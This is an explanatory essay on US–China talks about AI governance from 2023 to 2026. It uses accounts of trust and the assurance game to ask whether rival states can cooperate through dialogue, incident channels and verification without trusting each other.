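# Can rival states cooperate on AI without trusting each other?

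## Rival states and their talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) and compete to gain money, military strength and influence abroad from it. Since November 2023 their governments have also talked about its dangers. They have agreed to hold regular talks and to open a line for warnings, and their leaders have said in broad terms that humans should keep control of AI. Neither government trusts the other to keep a promise that it could gain by breaking, so it is unclear what the two can usefully agree on and why either would comply.

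One week in November 2026 shows the difficulty. On Monday the 16th, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. On Thursday, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, China. On Friday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

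Washington would not let China buy the best chips, yet said China had made a promise about how AI would be used in war. It is not certain that China made this promise. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the account of the meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In it Xi says that AI should always remain under human control, but the account contains nothing about an agreement on military decisions.

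### Competitor, adversary, enemy and partner

Officials use several terms loosely for a relationship like this one. A competitor wants the same thing as another state, such as customers, influence or the lead in a technology, without necessarily wishing it harm. An adversary works to weaken another state or block its aims, though the two are at peace. An enemy is a state that another is fighting or expects to fight. A partner works with another state towards a particular end for as long as that suits both. Allies also promise to help each other in war. Rival states are those that compete for power or advantage and may become enemies in war.

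These labels fit particular dealings better than whole countries, because two large governments deal with each other on hundreds of matters at once. China was a competitor, an adversary and a partner of the United States within the same few weeks of 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that had helped Iran strike American forces. Michael Kratsios, who advises Trump on science, alleged in a White House memo that Chinese entities were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on an industrial scale. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges that a California mayor had acted as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. Trump still made the trip, and the White House's fact sheet on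 it, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists Chinese orders for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods.

China and the United States describe their relationship differently. In Beijing, Xi told Trump that the countries "should be partners rather than rivals" (Townhall, 2026). Six months earlier, Bessent had said "We're always going to be rivals", but that there were things the two could do together (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year*, 2025). Bessent's description is closer to how both governments act. They are not enemies, but the dispute over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, could make them enemies. Xi raised Taiwan with Trump again in Shenzhen.

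A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Compute, the target of the American chip limits, means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. Arms control is restraint on weapons or their use that possible enemies agree to in order to lower the risk, damage or cost of war. Track-two dialogue brings together scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments. When serving officials join such talks, diplomats call them track 1.5; Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports one in August 2026. The meetings in the rest of this chronology were between officials who could speak for their states.

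### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The official record begins on 15 November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in nearby San Francisco. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, but the announcement gave no date or agenda. They also agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces, most of which China had broken off in 2022. The presidents did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would.

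Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and were the first between the two governments on AI alone. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

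Each side published its own summary afterwards. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", diplomatic wording that leaves room for considerable disagreement. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, including chip controls. The meeting produced no joint statement, common project or set of rules, and Geopolitechs considered the main achievement to be that a calm meeting had happened at all. That seems fair for a first meeting, but a second did not follow quickly. The governments later agreed to hold another round, but Biden left office before it took place.

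Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, again at an APEC summit. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. The statement covered only nuclear weapons, and it did not define human control or say how either country would show that it was complying.

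### Trump's return and the Beijing summit

Many observers expected Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, to restart the dialogue. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm and reports that its dealings with China over AI were mostly about chip exports and compute. A year and a half passed between Lima and the next announcement.

Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May 2026, the first by an American president since 2017, and only China reported that it produced an agreement on AI. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet covers beef, poultry, rare earths and the tolls on the Strait of Hormuz, but does not mention AI.

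Trump confirmed on Fox News that AI had come up. He wanted "some guardrails", but thought it hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was firmer on CNBC, saying that the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state groups from getting the most powerful models. Geopolitechs prints both interviews. Trump was describing a race in which restraint is a disadvantage, and Bessent a danger to both countries from third parties. Both descriptions can be true, and American policy drew on both for the rest of the year.

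At their Beijing summit, the United States and China both said they wanted a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and concluded that the governments meant different things by this, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. What Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity" let both presidents claim success, but only one government had announced a dialogue, and that dialogue had no date, agenda or named officials. The specialists whom Stanford University's DigiChina project consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* also treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

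### New York and Washington, September 2026

Preparations became public in the summer. Reuters reported a planned dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side told its own public that the other needed the talks more. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to a fear that it was losing ground. Bessent and Trump both said that America was far ahead.

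The first session was part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, has three paragraphs on the economic talks and one sentence on AI, which doesn't mention what was discussed. Four days later China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials had already met on AI in Geneva, but national security staff and diplomats ran those talks, while the officials who negotiated tariffs led the ones in New York.

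The public learned little about the substance of the talks, and that came from Bessent, who said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) compares this proposal with Trump's public statements that week. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

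Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced written results that went further than Trump's post. In separate texts, both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and the wording is almost the same except for the forum's name and the timing of the next exchange. The White House named the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the China–US AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also places it in November.

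The difference over the name is small but telling. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House as saying that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence. China's own text did not use the term. If the governments could not give matching accounts of what to call the subject, an outsider should be careful with any agreement that only one of them has described. (The plain names, the US–China AI dialogue and the AI incident channel, do for both versions.)

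The September texts left out most of the details needed to make the arrangements work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Chinese statement, however, was one page long and gave little detail. The agency found no major breakthrough in the summit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the friendship of two leaders.

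### The November round and the meeting in Shenzhen

In the following weeks, each side made known what it hoped for from the November round. At the start of October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, published a Chinese list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What Will China and the US Discuss in Their November AI Dialogue?"). A person involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account named three: a common scale for grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and the inclusion of AI in broader exchanges that would give other countries a voice.

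Speaking for the American side, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from AI's risks and to prevent misunderstandings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected it to cover checks on advanced systems before their release and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the round.

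Two days later Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's account, which Xiong reproduced, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI, and Trump named farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries in general. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account either. The claim that the presidents had agreed on something about military AI rests on what Bessent told CNBC the next day.

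Bessent may well have been right. Official summaries leave things out, and the White House itself did not mention AI in May when China announced a dialogue. Xi's remark about human control also fits Bessent's claim. But a general wish to keep AI under human control is much weaker than a rule for armed forces, and only an American official has described the rule.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had. Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the dialogue should take up next, ran on 24 November with a caption that still gave November as the month set for the round. Reuters and Xinhua, in their accounts of Shenzhen, do not present the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials could have met quietly, as they nearly did in New York, where AI was mentioned in only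 one sentence at the end of a trade report. If November passed without a round, the governments missed the only date they had set themselves on AI.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026. They have mainly trade to discuss, and AsiaOne expected them to take up cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce there.

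### The wider setting

Other governments have tried to bring the United States and China into wider agreements on AI. In Shenzhen Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reported. China says it wants common rules, preferably with the United Nations at the centre, and in July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization of 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, as Roytburg noted. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Neither the United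 States nor China signed. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework would have little effect without the United States and China, which lead the field, and the United States had just rejected the idea.

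### What is binding

The United States and China have produced political commitments on AI, but no treaty. A state that breaks a treaty violates international law. In a political commitment, a government only says publicly what it intends to do. If it doesn't follow through, it may lose some credibility, but the other side has no legal claim.

Some of these commitments are also firmer than others. The US–China AI dialogue and the AI incident channel are the firmest, because both governments announced them in nearly the same words, but they are still promises to talk and to build a line for warnings. No public text obliges either side to report any particular event, and 玉渊谭天 argued that the reporting arrangement had to be more than a verbal promise, with consequences for a side that fails to report. The Lima statement is a declaration of principle by two presidents, one of whom has since left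 office. The Shenzhen agreement on military AI so far has no published text that both governments accept. The two sides had agreed in September to sign the memorandum on military crises, but such documents usually record intentions and create no legal duties.

The trade promises from the same summits are not treaties either, but they are much more exact. ABC News reported that, according to the White House, China promised to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Anyone with the customs figures will be able to check whether it did. The AI commitments contain no quantity that an outsider could check. The rules on AI with real legal force are the American chip controls, which bind companies and carry penalties for breaking them. Washington wrote these controls without China's consent and can change them without it, as it did three days before the presidents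 met in Shenzhen.

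## What it means for one state to trust another

Without a treaty on AI, Washington and Beijing each have to judge what the other will do. People usually call a favourable judgement trust, and politicians who bargain with a rival tend to deny trusting it. *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collects some of these denials. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, publicly supported arms agreements with the Soviet Union, yet said the first fundamental was that Americans should not trust the Russians. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, said in a televised debate that he did not trust them either. The study calls such statements partly a ritual, by which speakers showed that the Soviets had not fooled them.

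Soviet officials said that verification, which means gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, should not start from total distrust. In their view, the parties began with confidence and gradually lost it if there was evidence of cheating, while the American view was that confidence had to be built from nothing through evidence of compliance.

Colby was recommending both agreements and distrust. Whether that makes sense depends on what trust is. Cooperation is easier to define. Two states cooperate when their interests partly conflict but each changes its conduct to suit the other, in exchange for the other doing likewise. Scholars disagree about what trust would add to this, and four of their accounts matter most for rival states.

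### Four accounts of trust

In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's account, which Wheeler (2008) summarises, a state trusts another if it believes the other would rather return its cooperation than exploit it. Alecsandru (2020), in *The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations*, a thesis on nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow, explains that Kydd divides states into those that do best when both sides cooperate and those that do best by cheating a partner who cooperates. A government cannot see directly which type it faces, so it estimates how likely the other state is to be the first type and cooperates if that likelihood is high enough. Rivals don't need to feel warmly toward each other to have this kind of trust. Washington would only have to think it likely enough that China would rather have both countries report AI accidents than have only the United States report them.

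The political theorist Russell Hardin based trust on the other side's reasons for looking after your interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, his trustworthy person takes your interests into their own because they want to keep the relationship going, which Hardin called encapsulated interest. This requires more than a shared interest. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, but neither needs to care whether they ever meet again. A shopkeeper wants a regular customer to return and so has a reason to keep that customer content. Trade gives China and the United States some reason of this sort, and anything that makes the relationship worth less to one of them, such as a new chip control, weakens that reason.

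Critics say that Hardin described reliability and called it trust. The encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He passes Hardin's test because he wants the relationship to last and serves most of their interests. But the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. This objection has less force between governments. A government that gets a prompt warning of an AI accident has what it needed, whatever the sender's motive, though it should still consider the motive when judging how long the warnings will continue.

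Aaron Hoffman and Nicholas Wheeler, who both study international politics, argue that trust involves exposure to harm. Hoffman's basic definition, as Wheeler reports it, is that one party trusts another when its interests depend on what the other does and it predicts that the other will at least do it no harm. According to Alecsandru, Wheeler later also described trust as expecting no harm where betrayal is always possible. But Hoffman points out that "risk-taking does not necessarily imply trust", since a state may take a risk because its other choices are worse.

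Hoffman and Wheeler also consider a more demanding idea of trust. Hoffman describes it as a belief that the other side feels responsible for honouring the trust, even when doing so goes against some of its own interests. Wheeler criticises Kydd using the philosopher Martin Hollis's argument that trust cannot rest on self-interest, because a person moved only by self-interest will break a promise as soon as it benefits them. The difference matters for rivals because penalties can support a prediction that the other side will do no harm, but not a belief that it feels bound to honour the trust.

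Rathbun's *Before Hegemony* (2011) distinguishes strategic trust from generalized trust. In strategic trust, under which he groups Kydd and Hardin, one party trusts another to do a particular thing because of what it knows about that party's interests. Generalized trust is an outlook in which other people are mostly trustworthy, and it isn't tied to a particular party or action. Because this outlook varies between individuals, two leaders with the same information about the same rival can reach different decisions. Rathbun studies the American debates over joining the League of Nations and founding the United Nations. He argues that only leaders who expected good faith from their partners would accept binding commitments, and that the concessions they had to make to more suspicious colleagues shaped both organisations.

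Generalized trust is a default. According to *Anarchical social capital* (2012), it does not involve a naive belief that everyone is trustworthy, and Rathbun accepts that a trusting person can still distrust a particular country. It therefore offers little help between Washington and Beijing, whose suspicions rest on plenty of specific information. It may matter more for open-ended promises, because leaders who agree to help each other in unforeseen situations cannot work out in advance what the other side's interests will be. A promise to warn each other of any serious AI emergency would be partly open-ended.

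These accounts also differ on who does the trusting. Kydd and Hardin can treat a state as a single actor with interests, which often outlast a president. Rathbun's outlook and the bond that Wheeler thinks leaders can form in person both belong to individuals. A state loses that person's outlook and bonds when they leave office, as Joe Biden did two months after the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

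A state must also be able to do what it promises. The encyclopedia makes both competence and willingness conditions of trust. A government may sincerely promise to report AI accidents but fail to do so because its own laboratories hide them. SIPRI adds that a state with tight central control is in one respect a safer partner, because its legislature and agencies are less likely to undo what its leader has signed. It sees no logical link between how open a society is and how well it keeps agreements. Americans therefore cannot infer from China's secrecy that it would cheat, although secrecy makes cheating harder to detect.

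### Reliance, predictability, verification and goodwill

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the reaction that is fitting when things go wrong. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed when it breaks, but has not been betrayed. Trust, Baier wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* observes that most later writers kept the betrayal and overlooked being let down. The milder phrase suits governments better. If Washington failed to warn Beijing of an accident, Beijing would probably not feel betrayed, since it never supposed that Washington was its friend, but it could fairly complain of being let down.

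Predictability alone does not justify even that complaint. Immanuel Kant walked through Königsberg at the same time every afternoon, and Pettit (2004) remarks that the town's washerwomen could rely on this without treating him as trustworthy. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* adds that if Kant was late one day, neighbours who had kept time by his walks without his knowledge could not accuse him of betrayal. Rival states constantly predict each other's conduct in the same way. Washington can be fairly sure that China will object to the next round of chip controls, and can plan for it, but China has not promised to object.

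Verification replaces an opinion about the other side with evidence of what it has done. Customs figures are enough to check China's promised coal purchases, but few promises are so easy to check. SIPRI notes that evidence can prove a violation but not complete compliance, because a breach may always have gone undetected. Verification can therefore reduce what a state has to take on trust but not eliminate it.

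Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as monitoring a partner less, and measure it by counting checks. They argue that game theorists often count cooperative moves instead, which confuses trust with the cooperation it produces. In their computer model, simple players meet repeatedly and lose a little of their payoff whenever they check what a partner did. A trusting player begins by checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player cooperates by default and checks only occasionally. If it catches a defection, it returns to checking every round. The model also includes a player designed to exploit this habit, which cooperates until the checks become rare and then defects for good.

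Players in the model copy whichever strategies earn most, and the trusting habit spread in many kinds of game. It raised cooperation most where the temptation to cheat was strong, because constant checking cuts into a player's earnings. When players sometimes defected by accident, trust helped in every kind of game, since players did not retaliate for mistakes they never saw. These results describe simple strategies in a population. Governments have more to fear from a rival that waits to cheat until nobody is checking, and saving money on inspectors is a poor reason to miss a violation that could change the military balance. The definition is still useful because it lets outsiders observe trust. It also makes Ronald Reagan's slogan "trust, but verify" almost a contradiction, since a state that verifies everything does not trust at all.

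Baier holds that trust means relying on someone's goodwill. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. People also often trust a stranger to behave decently without supposing that the stranger likes them. So a lack of goodwill between two rivals does not by itself rule out trust.

Given these distinctions, trust can be defined as the belief that another state will keep to an arrangement even when it could gain by breaking it. This goes beyond predicting that the state will comply, because the belief has to hold when the state is tempted to cheat. It does not require believing in the state's goodwill, since a state might keep its word out of pride or respect for law while wishing the other side ill.

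### The assurance game

How much trust a state needs depends on what it stands to lose. The simplest model of this is the assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers mutual cooperation but fears that the other will exploit it. Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each deciding whether to hold back from a risky military use of AI. Holding back counts as cooperating and going ahead as defecting. Each cell in the table shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

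| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In game theorists' notation, R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 4. T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, is 3. P, the payoff when both defect, is 2, and S, the payoff for cooperating alone, is 0. If state A is sure that state B will cooperate, A does best to cooperate too, since 4 is more than 3. If A is sure that B will defect, A does best to defect, since 2 is more than 0. Two states with identical and fairly peaceful preferences can therefore end up either both cooperating or both defecting, depending on what each expects of the other.

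Usually A is not sure. Let p be its estimate of the chance that B will cooperate. Cooperating then brings A an average of 4p, since it gets 4 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Defecting brings 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to p + 2. Cooperating is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. The general rule is:

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

Compared with defecting, A loses P − S if it cooperates and the other state defects, and gains R − T if both cooperate. Here A risks losing 2 to gain 1, so it needs odds of at least two to one that the other state will cooperate.

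The estimate p concerns what B will do, whereas trust in Kydd's sense concerns what B wants, and the two can differ. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that B prefers mutual cooperation, but thinks that even a B with that preference would cooperate only three times in four, because it has doubts about A. If a B without that preference would always defect, p is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, which is below the threshold. A then defects even though it believes B probably prefers mutual cooperation. For A, easing B's doubts can therefore matter as much as learning about B.

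A might have some protection if, for example, it would learn of B's defection early enough to restart its own programme before falling far behind. If this raises S from 0 to 1.5, A risks only 0.5 to gain 1, and the threshold falls to 1/3. A can then reasonably cooperate with a state that it thinks will probably cheat. If the protection were complete, so that S equalled P, the threshold would be zero. Protection against betrayal therefore reduces the trust that cooperation requires, without changing A's opinion of B.

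States do bargain for protection against their partners. Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied how Europe's microstates dealt with their partners over several centuries and found that most of them hedged. They agreed only to arrangements that gave them opt-out clauses, a large part in joint decisions, and expiry dates. Each of these limits what a small country loses if its partner turns on it. Hoffman, in *Building Trust*, goes further and argues that trusting relationships grow out of agreements that protect governments from their worst fears, including domination by outsiders. Microstates are not preparing for war with their partners, so they are an imperfect guide to Washington and Beijing. But if countries hedge even with partners like these, it would be odd to expect rivals to begin with trust.

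Protection against betrayal does not help if a state gains more by cheating than by cooperating. If T rises from 3 to 5, A does best to defect even when it is certain that B will cooperate. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation requires something that changes the reward for cheating, such as a penalty or the prospect of many later rounds. Outsiders cannot easily tell which game two governments are playing, because they may race in both. When Donald Trump said in May that guardrails were hard to impose while the countries were competing, he could have meant that America would lose by holding back alone, or that it would gain by going ahead while China held back. Early warning of Chinese cheating would address only the first problem.

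Real people also depart from these calculations. In laboratory games that Rathbun reviews, people who started a game expecting others to cooperate were more cooperative than their incentives alone would suggest, even in prisoner's dilemmas. People without that general trust defected even in assurance games, where cooperation would have left both players better off. A sufficiently suspicious leader might refuse an agreement whose safeguards would satisfy almost anyone else.

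### A state under watch and a state too weak to cheat

Suppose a state refrains from a forbidden AI training run only because inspectors would notice it. The encyclopedia's entry holds that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, at least beyond a certain point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes this point as a threshold of vigilance, and where it lies is an open question. Similarly, under Hoffman's definition, better inspection leaves the inspecting state less exposed and so leaves less room for trust. On Hardin's account, whether the inspected state is trustworthy depends on why it fears being caught. Hardin would count its compliance as trustworthy if it is afraid of ruining a relationship it values, but not if it fears only a military strike.

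Kydd's account also suggests that a state's good behaviour while being watched reveals little about whether it can be trusted. A state that prefers mutual cooperation will comply, but so will one that would cheat if it could do so unseen. An experiment that SIPRI describes found people reasoning this way. Students each supervised two workers and could watch one closely but not the other. The experimenters arranged for both workers to produce the same amount. When the supervisors then had to say which worker needed closer watching, almost all showed more trust in the one they had hardly watched. They could suspect that the other had worked only because someone was looking. Intelligence agencies differ from students, but they could reasonably draw the same inference, so a rival could pass inspections for years without gaining much trust.

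The other hard case is a state that keeps an agreement because it is too weak to break it. A small country with no advanced chips could promise never to train a frontier model, and everyone could count on the promise. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trustworthiness requires the power to betray, which this country lacks. The country may not even be cooperating, since the promise does not change its conduct. Hoffman's definition gives the right result only because of its opening condition, that one party's interests depend on what the other chooses to do. Other states can correctly predict that the country will not harm them, but their interests do not depend on its choices.

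Weakness may also be temporary. If China kept to a limit on training because American controls had left it short of compute, Washington would learn nothing about how China would behave with plenty, and China might stop complying once the shortage ended. Neither a state that complies because it is watched nor one that complies because it is weak gives others reason to trust that it would still comply when tempted to cheat. But monitoring can lead a state to do something useful that it would not otherwise do, which is why arguments for cooperation between rivals usually start there.

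### The argument for cooperation without trust

The case that rivals can manage without trust has four premises:

1. Talking costs each side less than it yields.
2. Some of their interests overlap.
3. Cheating can be made not to pay.
4. Cheating can be seen in time, without exposing vital secrets.

According to this argument, if all four hold, rival states can cooperate without trusting each other. The idea is old in arms control. Alecsandru recounts that in 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their theory of arms control on interests that potential enemies share, and that Schelling later wrote that diplomacy needs some common interest whether or not there is trust or goodwill.

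Most of the premises affect the payoffs of the assurance game. Overlapping interests make R better than P, which gives the states something to agree on. Penalties lower T, and timely detection raises S by shortening the period in which one side complies alone. In the example above, lowering T from 3 to 1 with S at 1.5 reduces the threshold to 1/7. Talking doesn't directly change any payoff, but without it two governments can hardly agree on what counts as cheating. The condition about secrets is included because an inspection thorough enough to reassure one state may show it where the other is vulnerable.

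On the more demanding views of trust, the conclusion is plainly true. None of the premises depends on goodwill, which is part of Baier's account, or on the sense of obligation that Wheeler takes from Hollis. The conclusion is also true if trust means believing that a state would keep its word even when it could gain by breaking it. When neither side can gain by cheating, neither needs a view on what the other would do if it could. Generalized trust is also unnecessary, at least for a narrow deal with clear terms. Rathbun would dispute the conclusion for open-ended commitments, because states can't set penalties for situations they haven't imagined.

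The answer is less clear under Kydd's definition. A state that needs only a 1/7 chance of compliance will cooperate if it estimates the chance at 1/5, even though it thinks the other side is four times as likely to cheat as to comply. If trust means only a high enough estimate, this state trusts the other, and cooperation without trust is impossible by definition. Perret and colleagues object to definitions with this result, and Alecsandru makes the same objection to Kydd's. But Kydd holds that trust plays no part when fear of punishment keeps both sides honest. On his usage, then, states can cooperate without trust when penalties alone keep them honest, but this is doubtful when a safeguard only reduces the loss from being cheated.

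On Hardin's account, the premises seem to be conditions that produce trust. If China keeps an agreement because it wants to keep benefiting from the relationship, that is what he means by encapsulated interest. Rathbun describes the mainstream theory of international institutions in the same way, with states that lack strategic trust setting up institutions to create it. James (2001) points out in *The Trust Paradox* that this is strange, because if one party trusts another only because incentives keep the other in line, it is unclear what vulnerability remains for the trust to be about. This part of the dispute is largely verbal, since Hardin's followers and critics could agree on what two governments do and why, and disagree only over whether to call it trust.

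The disagreement is about the vulnerability that remains despite safeguards. Since no inspection can prove complete compliance, a cooperating state is always somewhat vulnerable. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, holds that voluntary cooperation therefore requires trust, which he defines as accepting vulnerability while confident that the other side will not exploit it. He argues that some supposed examples of cooperation without trust are actually coercion. *Terms of Trust* makes a similar claim about war and peacemaking, that fundamentally opposed parties make no progress without some trust. Rathbun asks how states that do not trust each other at all would build the safeguards in the first place.

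The threshold is a partial answer. A state can take a risk without a confident belief if its estimate is good enough for the stakes, and when the stakes are small, a poor estimate will do. Setting up a line for warnings about AI incidents exposes neither country to much risk, so they can begin there with very little faith in each other. Giving up a military use of AI that might decide a war is much riskier. A state that cooperated alone could lose so much that even a small chance of undetected cheating would weigh heavily, so it would need either far better protection or a much higher opinion of its rival.

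## What talks can do without trust or agreement

The argument for cooperation without trust assumes that each side gains more from talking than it gives up. The gains depend on the purpose of the talks, and governments often pursue several purposes in one meeting. They can use talks to share information, as when one country's engineers explain to the other's how they test a model for dangerous abilities. In a crisis, talks can keep one side from misreading the other's actions. Governments can also use talks to prepare a bargain, by settling what its terms would mean before anyone commits to them.

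Some of what officials say about talks is meant for people outside the room. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This may have reassured American viewers, but it gave Chinese officials no reason to attend. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A meeting that produces no bargain can still be worth holding for one of these other purposes.

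### Cheap talk

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the US–China AI dialogue requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. The theory of cheap talk helps show when self-interest is enough. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. The listener should believe such a statement only if the speaker has no reason to lie. The listener can test for this by asking whether the speaker would want the statement to be believed even if it were false.

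Many warnings of shared danger pass this test. If Washington told Beijing that criminals were using a leaked model to break into banks in both countries, Chinese banks would look for the intruders. Beijing could act on the warning even if it thought badly of Washington, because Washington would gain little from making the story up, and a false warning would make Beijing slower to believe the next one.

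A government's promise to hold back from a risky military use of AI often fails to convince its rival, because the government would like to be believed whether or not the promise is true. In the assurance game described earlier, state A does better if B cooperates, whatever A itself does. A will therefore promise to cooperate whether or not it intends to, so B learns nothing from the promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game of the same kind. Talk has worked better in laboratory experiments. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1992 that players of a similar game mostly settled for the safe, worse outcome, but nearly always reached the better one once both could announce their plans. However, those players were risking small sums and had no history of deceiving each other.

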